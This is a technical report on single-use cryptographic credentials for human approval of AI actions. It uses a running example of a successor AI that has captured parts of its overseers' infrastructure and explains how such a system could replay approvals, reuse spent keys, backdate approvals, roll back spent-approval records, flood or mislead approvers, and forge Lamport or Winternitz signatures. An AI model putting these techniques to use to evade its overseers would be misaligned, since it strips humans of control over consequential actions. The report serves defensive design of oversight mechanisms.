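# Single-use credentials for human approvals that a later AI system cannot reuse

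## What reuse and capture mean

A single-use approval credential is a secret, or a device that holds one, that a human overseer can use only once, to permit one stated action by an AI system. An approval is the message that grants this permission, and a verifier (a person, a program or a chip) checks it before the action goes ahead. The tools for building such credentials come from cryptography and hardware security, and were often developed with more ordinary threats than AI in mind. In *Quantum Tokens for Digital Signatures*, Ben-David and Sattath (2016) proposed signing keys that work only once, and their examples were an accountant who might embezzle and an online computer that someone might hack. In this report, the threat is a later AI system that has taken over some of the machines and could try to reuse a credential.

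Suppose, as a running example, that overseers issue twelve credentials for a year. By June they have used five, each for one action. Credential number three, for instance, permitted one transfer of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a backup site. Then a new AI system, the successor, gains control of part of the infrastructure that its overseers built and acts against their wishes. What can it do with the five used credentials and the seven unused ones?

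People plan for such a case because AI systems already help build the systems that replace them. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. To slow this process, Anthropic waits 14 days before letting each new frontier model work on improving future ones, according to a passage by its chief executive that Häggström (2026) quotes with dismay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

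### Keys, hashes and signatures

Most of the mechanisms build on digital signatures. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, each signer has a private key $sk$ and a public key $pk$. The signer keeps $sk$ secret and uses it to compute a string of bits, the signature $sig = \text{sign}_{sk}(m)$, from a message $m$. Anyone may have $pk$ and use it to check that the signature matches the message by computing $\text{verify}_{pk}(m, sig)$, which returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject".

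Signers often sign a digest of the message instead of the message itself. A hash function, which is a public rule that condenses a message of any length into a short string, produces the digest. The function must be one-way. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a function as one-way if it is easy to compute but finding an input that yields a given output is computationally difficult. It must also be hard for an attacker to find two messages with the same digest, because a signature on either would then be valid for both.

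Cryptographers call a signature scheme secure if an attacker with feasible computing power, who can obtain signatures on messages of its choice, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on any other message. This is a strong guarantee against forgery, but it covers little of what people mean by reuse.

### Four abuses that all get called reuse

In the simplest version of the example, each credential is a private key and the verifier holds a list of the twelve matching public keys. "Reuse" can then mean four things, which differ in what the successor needs and how much it gains.

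Replay is the easiest attack. The successor finds approval number three in a log, with its message and signature, and presents it again to move the weights a second time. It doesn't need a secret or have to break any cryptography, because the overseers' signature on the message is genuine. A verifier that only checks signatures will accept the same approval every time it arrives, so stopping replay also requires a record of used approvals. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), which describes a prototype gateway for AI agents, likewise distinguishes checking a proof, which requires no memory, from stopping replay, which requires the gateway to store the nonces (values meant to occur only once) it has already seen.

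The successor can also sign again with a spent key, but it needs the private key behind number three, not just a copy of the approval. Signing does not use up a private key, so if the key is still on the signing device or a backup, the successor can keep signing new messages that permit entirely different actions. Ben-David and Sattath note that in classical cryptography, a person either knows the secret key or does not, and nothing controls how many times they use it. Unlike replay, which repeats five old actions, signing with a spent key lets the successor approve any action any number of times, unless the verifier refuses the key.

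The first use of an unspent credential looks normal, whoever makes it. If credentials six to twelve are unspent, the verifier will accept each of them once. Even a flawless single-use mechanism would therefore let the successor approve seven actions of its own choosing before stopping the eighth. How much that limit helps depends on the actions. Seven unwanted server restarts would be a nuisance, but one transfer of model weights to the wrong place may be enough to cause the entire loss.

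The remaining abuse is creating credentials that the overseers never issued. Whoever controls the issuer can exceed the limit of twelve by adding more public keys to the verifier's list. Backdating is another form of this abuse. The successor writes an approval and dates it in May, so that it appears to come from the overseers while they were still in charge. The signer chooses the date in an approval, so the successor can do this with a stolen key that was valid in May. Backdating works wherever signatures dated before a certain day are trusted, for example by an auditor or by a verifier processing a delayed queue.

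The first three abuses can all succeed even when the signature scheme is cryptographically secure. Even creation need not involve forgery if the successor holds the issuer's secret. Readers can easily take "unforgeable" in the description of an approval system to mean more than it does.

### What the successor may have captured

In the example, the successor has captured only part of the system. Ordinary signatures and a working verifier are enough to stop a successor that controls nothing, and no safeguard can stop one that controls every part, including the people. The mechanisms are useful between these extremes, so it matters which parts the successor has captured. The table covers the capture of each part separately, assuming that the others still work as designed.

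| Part under the successor's control | What this opens in the example | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Stored approvals | Attempts to replay the five old approvals | The record of spent approvals |
| Signing device | Seven approvals with unspent credentials; further signatures with the five spent keys, if the device still has them | For the spent keys, the record; for the seven, only their number |
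| Issuer | New credentials without limit | Nothing, unless the verifier has some other way to recognise the original twelve |
| Record of spent approvals | Nothing by itself | The need for an old approval or a key to present |
| Verifier | Any action that this verifier guards, with no approval at all | Other verifiers that guard the same action |
| People | Genuine approvals for actions that the successor picked | The number of credentials left |

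A successor may have the access described in more than one row. Controlling the record does not let it produce a signature, but if it also has the log, it can delete the five entries and present all five approvals as new. It can also mark numbers six to twelve as spent, which stops the overseers from approving anything, including any corrective step that needs approval.

Some designs merge two rows because the machine that checks approvals can also create them. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises AI agents' actions from a separate machine, the user's side and the gateway share a secret key, which each uses to compute the same short tag on a message. The tag takes less computation than a public-key signature and lets the gateway decide within microseconds. But *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that the gateway could use the key to produce a valid tag itself. A successor that captures the gateway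 could therefore forge approvals. It wouldn't need them to get an action past the gateway, since a captured gateway would already allow it, but they could mislead an auditor who later reads the log or any other machine that accepts the same key. With public-key signatures, the verifier can check approvals but has no key to sign them.

Designers can also store the master secret separately from the signing tokens. Ben-David and Sattath suggest that an administrator keep the secret on an offline computer and put only a limited number of tokens on the online one, since a thief can do less with a few tokens than with the secret that makes them. In the example, a successor that takes over the online machine gets seven approvals and cannot make more.

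A claim that a mechanism prevents reuse can be tested only if it names the abuse being prevented and the part of the system the successor has captured. For example, a record of spent approvals stops replay by a successor that has captured the log, but it stops no abuse if the successor has captured the record itself. Claims about key erasure, tamper-resistant chips or quantum tokens need to specify both things too.

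### States that nobody can copy

A private key is a string of bits, so anyone who can read it can copy it, and no one can show afterwards that no copy exists. The overseers could destroy the signing device the day before the successor reaches it and still not know whether some earlier system kept the keys. Several of the later mechanisms try to avoid this problem by replacing the key with a quantum state.

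*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), a textbook, starts from the qubit, a system with two classical states, 0 and 1, that can also be in a combination of them:

$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle, \qquad |\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1.$$

The symbol $|\psi\rangle$ stands for a column of two complex numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If neither is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. Nobody can read these numbers directly. A measurement in the standard basis gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$. It leaves the qubit in the state matching the outcome, so the original $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lost.

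Two superpositions come up constantly:

$$|+\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\big), \qquad |-\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle - |1\rangle\big).$$

Measuring $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$ in the standard basis gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so this measurement cannot distinguish them. The Hadamard operation turns $|+\rangle$ into $|0\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ into $|1\rangle$, so a person who applies it before measuring can tell the two apart with certainty. This amounts to measuring in a second basis. However, the same procedure applied to $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$ gives 0 or 1 with equal probability.

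If someone prepares a qubit at random in one of the four states $|0\rangle$, $|1\rangle$, $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ and hands it over without revealing its basis, the recipient has to guess which basis to measure it in. The right basis reveals the state, but the wrong one gives a random answer and destroys the information, so the recipient cannot try again. Ben-David and Sattath's signing tokens apply this to signatures, using many qubits per token. Measuring the token in one basis signs a 0 and measuring it in the other signs a 1, and a holder with one token cannot do both.

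A holder who could copy the token would escape the choice by measuring each copy in a different basis. The no-cloning theorem rules this out, and its proof takes a few lines. Imagine a machine $U$ that takes any state $|\psi\rangle$ together with a blank qubit in some fixed state $|\phi\rangle$, and returns two copies of $|\psi\rangle$. It must at least copy the two classical states:

$$U|0\rangle|\phi\rangle = |0\rangle|0\rangle, \qquad U|1\rangle|\phi\rangle = |1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

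Quantum operations are linear: what an operation does to a sum of states is the sum of what it does to each. These two equations therefore already settle what the machine does to $|+\rangle$:

$$U|+\rangle|\phi\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle\big).$$

Two real copies of $|+\rangle$ would be

$$|+\rangle|+\rangle = \tfrac12\big(|0\rangle|0\rangle + |0\rangle|1\rangle + |1\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle\big).$$

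These are different states. Measuring both qubits in the standard basis always gives two equal results for the machine's output, but two real copies would give different results half the time, so no such machine exists.

The theorem is narrower than its name. It forbids perfect copies of an arbitrary unknown state. Approximate copies of limited accuracy are possible, and a scheme has to show that they are not good enough to cheat with. Copying $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ is easy for anyone who knows that the qubit is in one of those two. And a person who knows how a state was made can simply make another. No-cloning therefore protects a token against its holder and does nothing against its issuer, which is why the row for the issuer in the table stays as bleak for quantum tokens as for ordinary keys. (One-shot signatures are an attempt to do better.)

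The textbook adds that the same proof shows nobody can copy an unknown probability distribution from a single sample, so this limit is not specific to quantum mechanics. No one builds tokens out of dice, presumably because the holder has only the sample to show, and the sample is an ordinary number that the holder can copy freely. A qubit that has not been measured can still be used for either of two jobs, unlike a record of a single outcome.

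### What a valid signature proves

Suppose that in July the verifier receives an approval with a valid signature from key number eight, which nobody has used before. NIST describes such a signature as evidence that can be used to show a third party that the claimed signer produced it. But under the NIST standard, the system's security depends on the signer keeping the private key secret. If the successor may have captured the signing device, the verifier can't be sure the key is still secret.

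Shirey's glossary distinguishes technical from legal non-repudiation. Technical non-repudiation is the assurance that the private key matching a given public key made the signature. Legal non-repudiation concerns how well anyone can establish who possessed or controlled that key. Mathematics provides the technical assurance, but overseers need locks, guards, hardware and witnesses to establish who had the key.

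A further gap is that a signature from the right person doesn't prove they understood what they were approving. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes key-holder non-repudiation, which existing tools achieve reliably, from intent non-repudiation, which would prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect that followed. The review treats intent non-repudiation as an open problem. A person approves a task and an AI system works out which operations it requires, but the reasoning that connects the two leaves no cryptographic trace. For example, an overseer might use credential eight to approve "resume the training run" after reading an AI-written summary, when the run's settings also copy the weights to an outside server. The signature would be valid and the credential would be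 used only once, but neither fact would show that the overseer intended to approve the copying.

Surapani and colleagues think more cryptography cannot close this gap. They think it can be bridged either by bringing in a human for each consequential action or by formally proving that the final action must fall within the original instruction. The twelve credentials are a version of the human route, and how well they work depends on how specific the approvals are. An approval that names the exact operation, its target and its settings leaves a machine much less to fill in than "Resume the training run", though the overseer still has to understand what those settings do.

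## Tying an approval to one action and spending it once

Suppose an overseer uses credential six to approve one transfer of model weights to a backup site. The verifier must check that the transfer about to run is the one she signed, and that nobody has used her approval before. Ordinary signatures and a record of used approvals can do both. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway of this kind, which sits between an AI agent and its tools. They say none of its cryptographic parts is new, so it is a good example of the standard method.

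### From an action to a spent approval

The gateway first converts the action to a canonical form, meaning one agreed way to write it. Otherwise, the same action could be written with its fields in a different order or with a shortened file path, and each version would produce a different digest. So the gateway puts the fields in a fixed order, writes file paths in full, and rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. The result, $\Delta$, includes the tool, its arguments and targets, who asked, and when the request expires.

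The gateway then computes the digest $h = H(\Delta)$ and hashes it again together with an identifier for this approval and a nonce $n$. Leaving out two fields that matter less here, the value to sign is

$$c = H(h, \text{id}, n).$$

Each field in the hash input has a label. Without labels, identifier 12 with nonce 34 would give the same string as identifier 123 with nonce 4, so a signature on one would be valid for the other.

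The overseer reads the action on her phone and signs $c$ with a private key stored there. When the agent asks to proceed, the gateway checks the signature and the expiry date, marks the approval as spent, and runs the action from its own stored copy of $\Delta$. If the agent sends different arguments, the digests don't match and nothing runs. The gateway must check that the approval is unspent and mark it spent in one indivisible ("atomic") step. Otherwise, two copies of the request that arrive at the same moment could both pass the check before the gateway marks the approval as spent.

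For dangerous actions, it is usually safer for the gateway to mark a credential as spent before acting. If it moves the weights first and crashes before marking credential six, it will treat that credential as unused when it restarts. If it marks the credential first and then crashes, the overseers lose a credential and the weights may not have moved.

### Who picks the nonce

If the signer picks the nonce, the verifier must remember the nonces it has seen to recognise a repeat. In *RFC 9449*, an IETF internet standard for proving that a program holds a key, each proof contains an identifier chosen by the signer. A server can store the identifier for as long as it would still accept the proof, and decline any request that repeats it. The standard recommends accepting a proof for only seconds or minutes, which keeps the list short, but says that strict checking may be infeasible when several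 servers share no state. One participant in *DPoP & resource leaks*, a discussion thread about the standard, says that recent drafts played down the check largely because of performance and scale.

With twelve approvals a year, the record of used approvals has only twelve entries, so scale is not a problem. But if an approval stays valid until December, its entry must last until then, and someone has to keep the later AI system from erasing it.

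The verifier can avoid part of this burden by choosing the nonce itself. It sends the overseer an unpredictable number, called a challenge, accepts one signature that covers it, and then deletes the challenge. An old approval fails because its challenge is no longer stored. To prevent replay, the verifier only needs to keep the short list of challenges that nobody has answered yet.

Challenges also prevent stockpiling. The IETF gives the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs with future dates on an office computer and takes them home, away from the bank's audit controls. Similarly, a successor that holds the signing device for one afternoon in June could sign an approval dated December and keep it after the overseers recover the device. It can't do this if the approval has to cover a number that the verifier won't draw until December. The drawback is that the overseer and the verifier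 must be in contact when she signs.

*RFC 9449* allows servers to accept the same nonce many times during its lifetime, so the nonce limits only the age of a proof, and the server still has to track identifiers. Even a strict one-time challenge doesn't stop the successor from answering with a spent key that still exists. Limiting the overseers to twelve approvals therefore requires a lasting record of which credentials they have spent.

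### One decision carried out twice

An approved action can happen twice even when a service accurately records the use of every token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one transfer of $500. A service issues a single-use token, the agent spends it, and the bank pays, but the bank's acknowledgement gets lost. Unsure whether the payment went through, the agent asks again. The service issues a second single-use token, and the bank pays another $500. No token has been reused, but the user has paid twice for a transfer they approved once. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

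Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the decision instead of uses of the token. It defines an authorisation as

$$\alpha = (\sigma, e_u, b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the action in canonical form, $e_u$ is the particular moment at which the user confirmed it, and $b$ is the number of times it may happen, usually one. CapLease then enforces three bounds:

$$N_{\text{issue}}(\alpha) \le b, \qquad N_{\text{admit}}(\alpha) \le b, \qquad N_{\text{effect}}(\alpha) \le b.$$

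The first limits how many permissions the service creates, because the service keeps only one record for each pair of action and confirmation and returns that record when the agent asks again. The second limits how many attempts may start, because an atomic step moves the permission from "issued" to "prepared" and only one request can make that change. The third limits what happens in the world, and for this CapLease depends on the bank. Every retry carries the same key, and the bank has to recognise the key and return the earlier result instead of paying again (engineers call such a service idempotent). When the researchers tested a service that ignored the key, duplicates reappeared.

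In the CapLease experiments, agents from three model families were tested on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. A service that tracked only token identifiers blocked every reuse of an old token but issued a new token for every repeated request, while CapLease issued none.

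The identifier-only service fails almost by definition, since it keeps no record of the decision behind a token. The 39.8% figure is more useful because it comes from agents that nobody was attacking. However, it covers only runs in which something had already become unclear, so it doesn't show how often ordinary work would lead to a double payment.

Xu and colleagues also built a plain server ledger that keeps the same records as CapLease but gives the agent only a reference to them. The ledger did exactly as well, so they reasonably conclude that the protection comes from durable memory and atomic updates, and that the token's format adds nothing.

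A fixed stock of twelve credentials already works as such a budget, because repeating the transfer would use up credential seven. The danger returns if a machine converts one human "yes" into tokens, or if a lost acknowledgement leads a tired overseer to sign again for a transfer that has already happened. CapLease also depends on tools being labelled correctly at the start. When the researchers mislabelled tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security cases ended in unsafe execution.

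### Showing the overseer the true action

Binding a signature to an action does little good if the overseer has read a false description of that action. Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval protects an action only if someone who compromises the agent still cannot produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. They borrow the second condition from European payment rules, which link each authentication code to the amount and payee that the payer sees, so changing either one voids the code.

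They tested the two halves separately in 27,108 scripted trials, using simulated approvers. Some attacks came after the approval, such as changing the arguments or presenting a used approval again. These attacks succeeded every time against approvals that named only a session or run, and never against the full gateway.

To test the display, the researchers took 609 pairs of a user's task and an injected attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, and let the agent lie about what it was doing. When the approver read the agent's own description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. When trusted code generated the text from $\Delta$, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking anyone. These figures assume an approver who carefully compares the screen with the task. When a simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, 54% of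 the attacks still succeeded with the trusted display. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

Fifteen current language models also judged requests. They caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted display. In one case, an agent emailed a report as asked but added a hidden recipient, and all fifteen models approved the request based on the agent's description but refused it based on the trusted display. They also refused 16% of harmless requests on the trusted display, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part in any of these tests, so the results support generating the display from the action itself but don't show how often a human overseer would notice a wrong destination.

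Approving on a phone has a weakness that the trials didn't test. The part of the phone that signs $c$ does not display what $c$ stands for, so the overseer sees whatever the web page shows her. A successor that controls the page could show her a server restart and collect her signature on a transfer of weights. Kodathala and colleagues' machine-checked proofs explicitly assume that the page shows the action correctly, and the proof tool finds this attack when they drop that assumption. They also report that approving on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted window on the agent's own machine, but none of their experiments compromised that machine's display, which a successor might well do.

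Flooding the approver with requests also succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human, even with limits on the number of requests. Twelve credentials would at least cap the number of mistaken approvals.

Existing software falls short of the gateway. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the programs that run AI agents, by testing nine and reading the code of the tenth. They could measure how well eight approval mechanisms tied an approval to one action. Three passed, one passed in part, and four let someone change the action after approval. In five mechanisms, an approval normally worked only once but could be reused after someone restored an earlier state of the run.

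### Restoring an old record

This last failure is the method's main weakness. A "spent" mark is data, so anyone who restores a copy from before the mark was made erases it. Suppose the overseers have a backup from March, when they had used two credentials, and by June they have used five. A successor that can restore the backup in June makes the third, fourth and fifth approvals look unused, provided they haven't expired. Signing the record doesn't help, because the March copy also has a genuine signature.

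*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone can reuse a one-time approval by rewinding an agent to a checkpoint. An employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, uses it, rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, and directs it at a different customer. Both attempts succeeded when the deletion service checked only the signature. The service rejected every attempt once it kept its own list of used approvals, which the rewind didn't affect. Two attempts are very few, but whether a valid signature passes a signature check depends little on chance. *ACRFence* also cites a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an operator restored a snapshot.

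This can happen without anyone tampering with the backup. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found failures of this kind in all five agent frameworks they tested, even though the recovery systems restored every saved item accurately. Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo what has happened in the outside world, so a run that resumes from before a payment can reuse a one-time approval to pay again.

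An approval that answers a challenge can also be reused if someone restores the verifier to a moment when it was waiting for that answer, because it will accept the old approval again. Restoring a snapshot from before the challenge was drawn may be no safer, because this can also restore the virtual machine's source of randomness, and the verifier could then draw the same challenge twice. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, studied cryptographic failures that follow from reusing snapshots. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux produced the same random bits each time it resumed from the same snapshot.

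The verifier may be unable to detect that its record of used approvals has been replaced with an older copy. *Rollbaccine* (2025) explains that a program restarting on old data can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary crash. A hardware counter that only goes up can expose the old copy. Alternatively, the record can be kept where the later AI system cannot restore an earlier version.

### Records that other people keep

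A replicated log keeps copies of the record on several machines. In *Nimble*, Angel, Basu and colleagues designed one for programs in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. Small trusted programs called endorsers each hold the latest entry of the log in protected memory. To check that a record is current, the reader sends a new random number, and a set number of endorsers must sign it together with the latest entry. An old answer fails because it contains a different random number, and the endorsers have no command for returning to an earlier entry. Writing an entry to storage spread across regions takes about 30 milliseconds, far less than a human needs to read a request.

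How much protection a quorum gives depends on how many replicas can lie or forget. Suppose that $n$ replicas keep the record, and the verifier acts once $q$ of them confirm that credential six is unspent and mark it spent. To use the credential again, the successor needs $q$ new confirmations. It can get $n - q$ of them from replicas that never saw the first use, so it has to control or roll back

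$$q - (n - q) = 2q - n$$

of the others. With five replicas and a quorum of three, one bad replica is enough. A quorum of four raises the number to three, but then any two replicas can block every approval by staying silent. Blocking is the safer failure, unless the overseers need an approval to shut something down.

Nimble can work with a bare majority because it assumes that its endorsers never give false answers or lose state. Its threat model excludes physical attacks and leaks from the protected hardware. *Chimera* (2026) shows why the assumption about lost state matters, since a node rolled back after voting may vote again even though its protected code is intact. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, prove that reliable storage is possible even when replicas roll back. One version of their result requires the number of failures to stay under a threshold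 throughout, while the other allows any number of replicas to roll back, provided that it doesn't happen too often.

Those conditions are plausible for power cuts, but a successor with the administrator's password for every replica can roll them all back at once, as often as it likes. Protection therefore depends on how many parties the successor would have to compromise separately, so five servers under one cloud account count as one replica. Overseers who want five independent replicas need other organisations to run them, preferably on different software and with no shared administrator.

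Public ledgers go further by having many strangers keep the record. In *Giving State to the Stateless*, Kaptchuk, Green and Miers use a public ledger to store state for a device that can't store its own. They argue that using a remote server or small cluster instead only shifts the trust to those machines. The computer that relays the ledger can show the device an old copy with a genuine proof of publication, so their design requires the computer to publish a commitment to each input before the device will process it. Replaying an old copy then makes the device repeat an old computation, but cannot make it run that step on a different input.

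That is enough for many secret computations, where the attacker learns nothing new from a repeat, but overseers also need each approval to work only once. The successor couldn't redirect approval three to a new destination, but the device might release the same permission again, and the weights would move a second time. The verifier also has to know that its copy is current, for example by posting a random number and waiting for it to appear.

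On many public ledgers, even that proof can be forged with enough computing power. Proof-of-work ledgers, such as Bitcoin's, let computers add blocks of entries by doing large amounts of calculation, and Kaptchuk and colleagues note that forging a proof of publication there is expensive but not infeasible. The newest entries are the least secure. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) finds that the campaign against the cryptocurrency never sustained majority control of the mining but still increased the depth of reorganisations, in which the network discards its latest blocks for a competing version. A "spent" mark in one of those blocks could vanish. Overseers who approve one action a month can wait until many later blocks cover the mark. How long they need to wait depends on the successor's computing power, which may be large if it has captured a data centre.

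## Classical one-time signatures

A verifier that records every approval it has accepted can stop a second use, but only while someone protects the record. A credential that stopped working after one use would be safer. Leslie Lamport proposed the one-time signature in 1979. It needs only a hash function, and its descendants are in official standards. Despite its name, it doesn't prevent a second use, because it relies on the signer to use each key only once, and a thief who steals the key can ignore that rule.

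### Lamport's scheme

Suppose an overseer wants to sign a single bit. She picks two random secrets, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and publishes their hashes, $H(x_0)$ and $H(x_1)$. She reveals $x_0$ to sign a 0, or $x_1$ to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare the result with the published value. Because $H$ is one-way, nobody can use the other hash to recover the secret she kept.

A longer message needs one such pair for every bit. For three bits she picks six secrets:

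| Bit | Secret that signs a 0 | Secret that signs a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $a_0$ | $a_1$ |
| Second | $b_0$ | $b_1$ |
| Third | $c_0$ | $c_1$ |

Her signature on the message 101 is the list $a_1, b_0, c_1$. The verifier hashes the three values and compares them with the corresponding published hashes. A forger would need $c_0$, which the signer has not revealed, to turn this into a signature on 100.

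Now suppose she uses the same key again to sign 011, which reveals $a_0, b_1, c_1$. Anyone who has seen both signatures knows five of the six secrets and can sign 111 and 001, neither of which she approved. They still cannot sign messages ending in 0.

In practice she would sign a 256-bit digest, which takes 512 secrets. At 32 bytes each, the secrets make up a private key of 16,384 bytes. The public key consists of 512 hashes and is the same size. A signature reveals 256 secrets, or 8,192 bytes. For twelve credentials, the verifier would have to store almost 200 kilobytes of public keys. The signer can save space by storing one random 32-byte seed and computing all 512 secrets from it, but a thief then only has to copy the seed.

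### Winternitz chains

The Winternitz scheme shortens the signature by signing several bits at a time. Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, the NIST publication that approves such schemes for US government use, explain it by writing the digest as a number in some base $b$ and giving each digit its own chain of hashes. In base 4 a chain has three steps:

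$$x \;\to\; H(x) \;\to\; H(H(x)) \;\to\; H(H(H(x))) = \text{pub}$$

The signer starts with a secret $x$ and publishes the end of the chain, $H^3(x)$. To sign the digit $N$, she reveals $H^N(x)$, the value after $N$ steps. The verifier applies the remaining $3 - N$ steps and checks that the result matches the published value.

On its own this is insecure, because anyone can move forward along a chain. A forger who sees $H(x)$, the signature on the digit 1, can hash it once more and get the signature on the digit 2. The signer therefore also signs a checksum of the digits $N_k$, using extra chains:

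$$C = \sum_k (b - 1 - N_k).$$

Raising any digit of the digest lowers the checksum $C$, so at least one digit of the checksum must decrease, and the forger would have to move backwards along that digit's chain.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of a short digest, 63F1E90B in base 16. Its eight digits add up to 59, so the checksum is $8 \times 15 - 59 = 61$, which is 3D in base 16, and the signature contains ten chain values. If a forger raises the leading 6 to a 7, which takes one extra hash, the checksum falls to 60, or 3C. To sign the C, the forger needs the value 12 steps along the last chain, but the signature contains only the value after 13.

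For a 256-bit digest, base 16 needs 67 chains and produces a 2,144-byte signature, about a quarter the size of Lamport's. Base 256 needs 34 chains and produces a 1,088-byte signature, but each chain has 255 steps, so creating a key takes 8,670 hashes instead of 1,005.

### Twelve keys under one root

A Merkle tree combines the twelve one-time public keys into a single hash, so the verifier doesn't have to store them separately. The signer hashes each key to make a leaf, hashes the leaves together in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one value remains. This value, the root, serves as the long-term public key.

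To use one of the keys, the signer must show that it belongs to the tree. In Cooper and colleagues' example, the tree holds eight keys, $k_0$ to $k_7$, and the verifier knows only the root $h_{0-7}$. With a signature made by $k_2$, the signer sends $k_2$ and three other hashes: $h_3$, $h_{01}$ and $h_{4-7}$. The verifier then computes

$$h_2 = H(k_2), \quad h_{23} = H(h_2 \,\|\, h_3), \quad h_{0-3} = H(h_{01} \,\|\, h_{23}), \quad H(h_{0-3} \,\|\, h_{4-7}),$$

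where $\|$ joins two strings, and accepts the key if the last value equals the root. Twelve credentials fit in a tree with sixteen leaves, where the proof takes four hashes, or 128 bytes.

For the overseers, the tree has two useful side effects. Every signature includes the number of its leaf, so the record of spent credentials can be as simple as twelve boxes to tick. The root also fixes the set of keys. A successor that captures the issuer after the setup can't slip a thirteenth key into the finished tree, because it would need a different input with the same hash. It would have to get the verifier to accept a new root. (If the issuer has kept the seed, of course, the successor can use the keys that are already there.)

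The standard versions of these trees come in fixed sizes that don't match the number of credentials the overseers need. For the two schemes NIST approves, LMS and XMSS, the smallest approved trees have 32 and 1,024 leaves. Suppose the overseers put their twelve credentials in a 32-leaf tree and have used five. A successor that captures the signing device gets 27 unused keys instead of seven, unless somebody has configured the verifier to reject every leaf after the twelfth.

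Both schemes also have versions in which the keys of a top tree sign the roots of lower trees, whose keys sign the messages. This makes it easy to spread credentials over several devices, but whoever controls the top tree can endorse a new tree of credentials. Cooper and colleagues point out that the top key has no further use once it has signed all the lower trees, so the overseers could destroy it.

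### What a second signature gives away

The three-bit example showed that signing twice with one key lets outsiders forge. How bad this is for a full-size key depends on how many signatures they have seen. Suppose that a Lamport key has signed $t$ random digests, and a forger wants to sign another random digest. At any one bit, the forger lacks the secret only if all $t$ digests had the opposite bit there, which happens with probability $2^{-t}$. The forger needs the right secret at all 256 places, so the chance is

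$$p_t = (1 - 2^{-t})^{256}.$$

| Signatures under one key | Chance that a new random digest can be forged |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{-256}$ |
| 2 | about $2^{-106}$ |
| 3 | about $2^{-49}$ |
| 4 | about $2^{-24}$ |
| 5 | about $2^{-12}$, or 1 in 3,400 |

A Lamport key would therefore remain secure after one accidental reuse, since nobody can try $2^{106}$ digests. But if the overseers had misunderstood the scheme and signed all five of their approvals with the same key, the successor could use the log to forge a valid approval without the private key. It would write its own approval and vary some harmless part, such as a nonce, until the digest was one it could sign. This would take about 3,400 attempts, which a laptop can make in a fraction of a second.

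These odds assume that the forger had no influence on the signed messages, which may be wrong if an AI system drafts the actions that overseers approve. In a version that signs messages without hashing them, getting the overseer to sign 000 and then 111 would reveal every secret. Hashing prevents an attacker from choosing the digest directly, but the attacker can still compute many digests in advance and look for three where signatures on two reveal every secret needed to sign the third. A random set of three has this property with probability $2^{-106}$. Since $n$ digests contain on the order of $n^3$ sets of three, about $2^{36}$ digests are likely to include one with this property. That figure counts only the hashing, and finding the right three would itself require an enormous search.

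A second signature weakens a Winternitz key much more. Signing a digit reveals every later value in that digit's chain, so after two signatures a forger can sign any digest in which every digit, including those of the checksum, is at least as high as the lower of the two signed digits in the same position. Bruinderink and Hülsing analysed such two-message attacks on both schemes, and their formula gives a forger a chance of about $2^{-35}$ of being able to sign another digest, for 256-bit digests in base 16. An attacker who can choose the signed messages would need to prepare only about $2^{12}$ digests, and could easily check every set of three for two whose signatures allow the third to be forged.

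Fluhrer (2023), in *Oops, I did it again revisited; another look at reusing one-time signatures*, found a mistake in Bruinderink and Hülsing's analysis of Winternitz signatures. They had treated the checksum as random to simplify the calculation, although the digest determines it. Fluhrer instead generated many pairs of random digests and computed exactly how hard forgery would be for each pair. The difficulty varied a lot between pairs.

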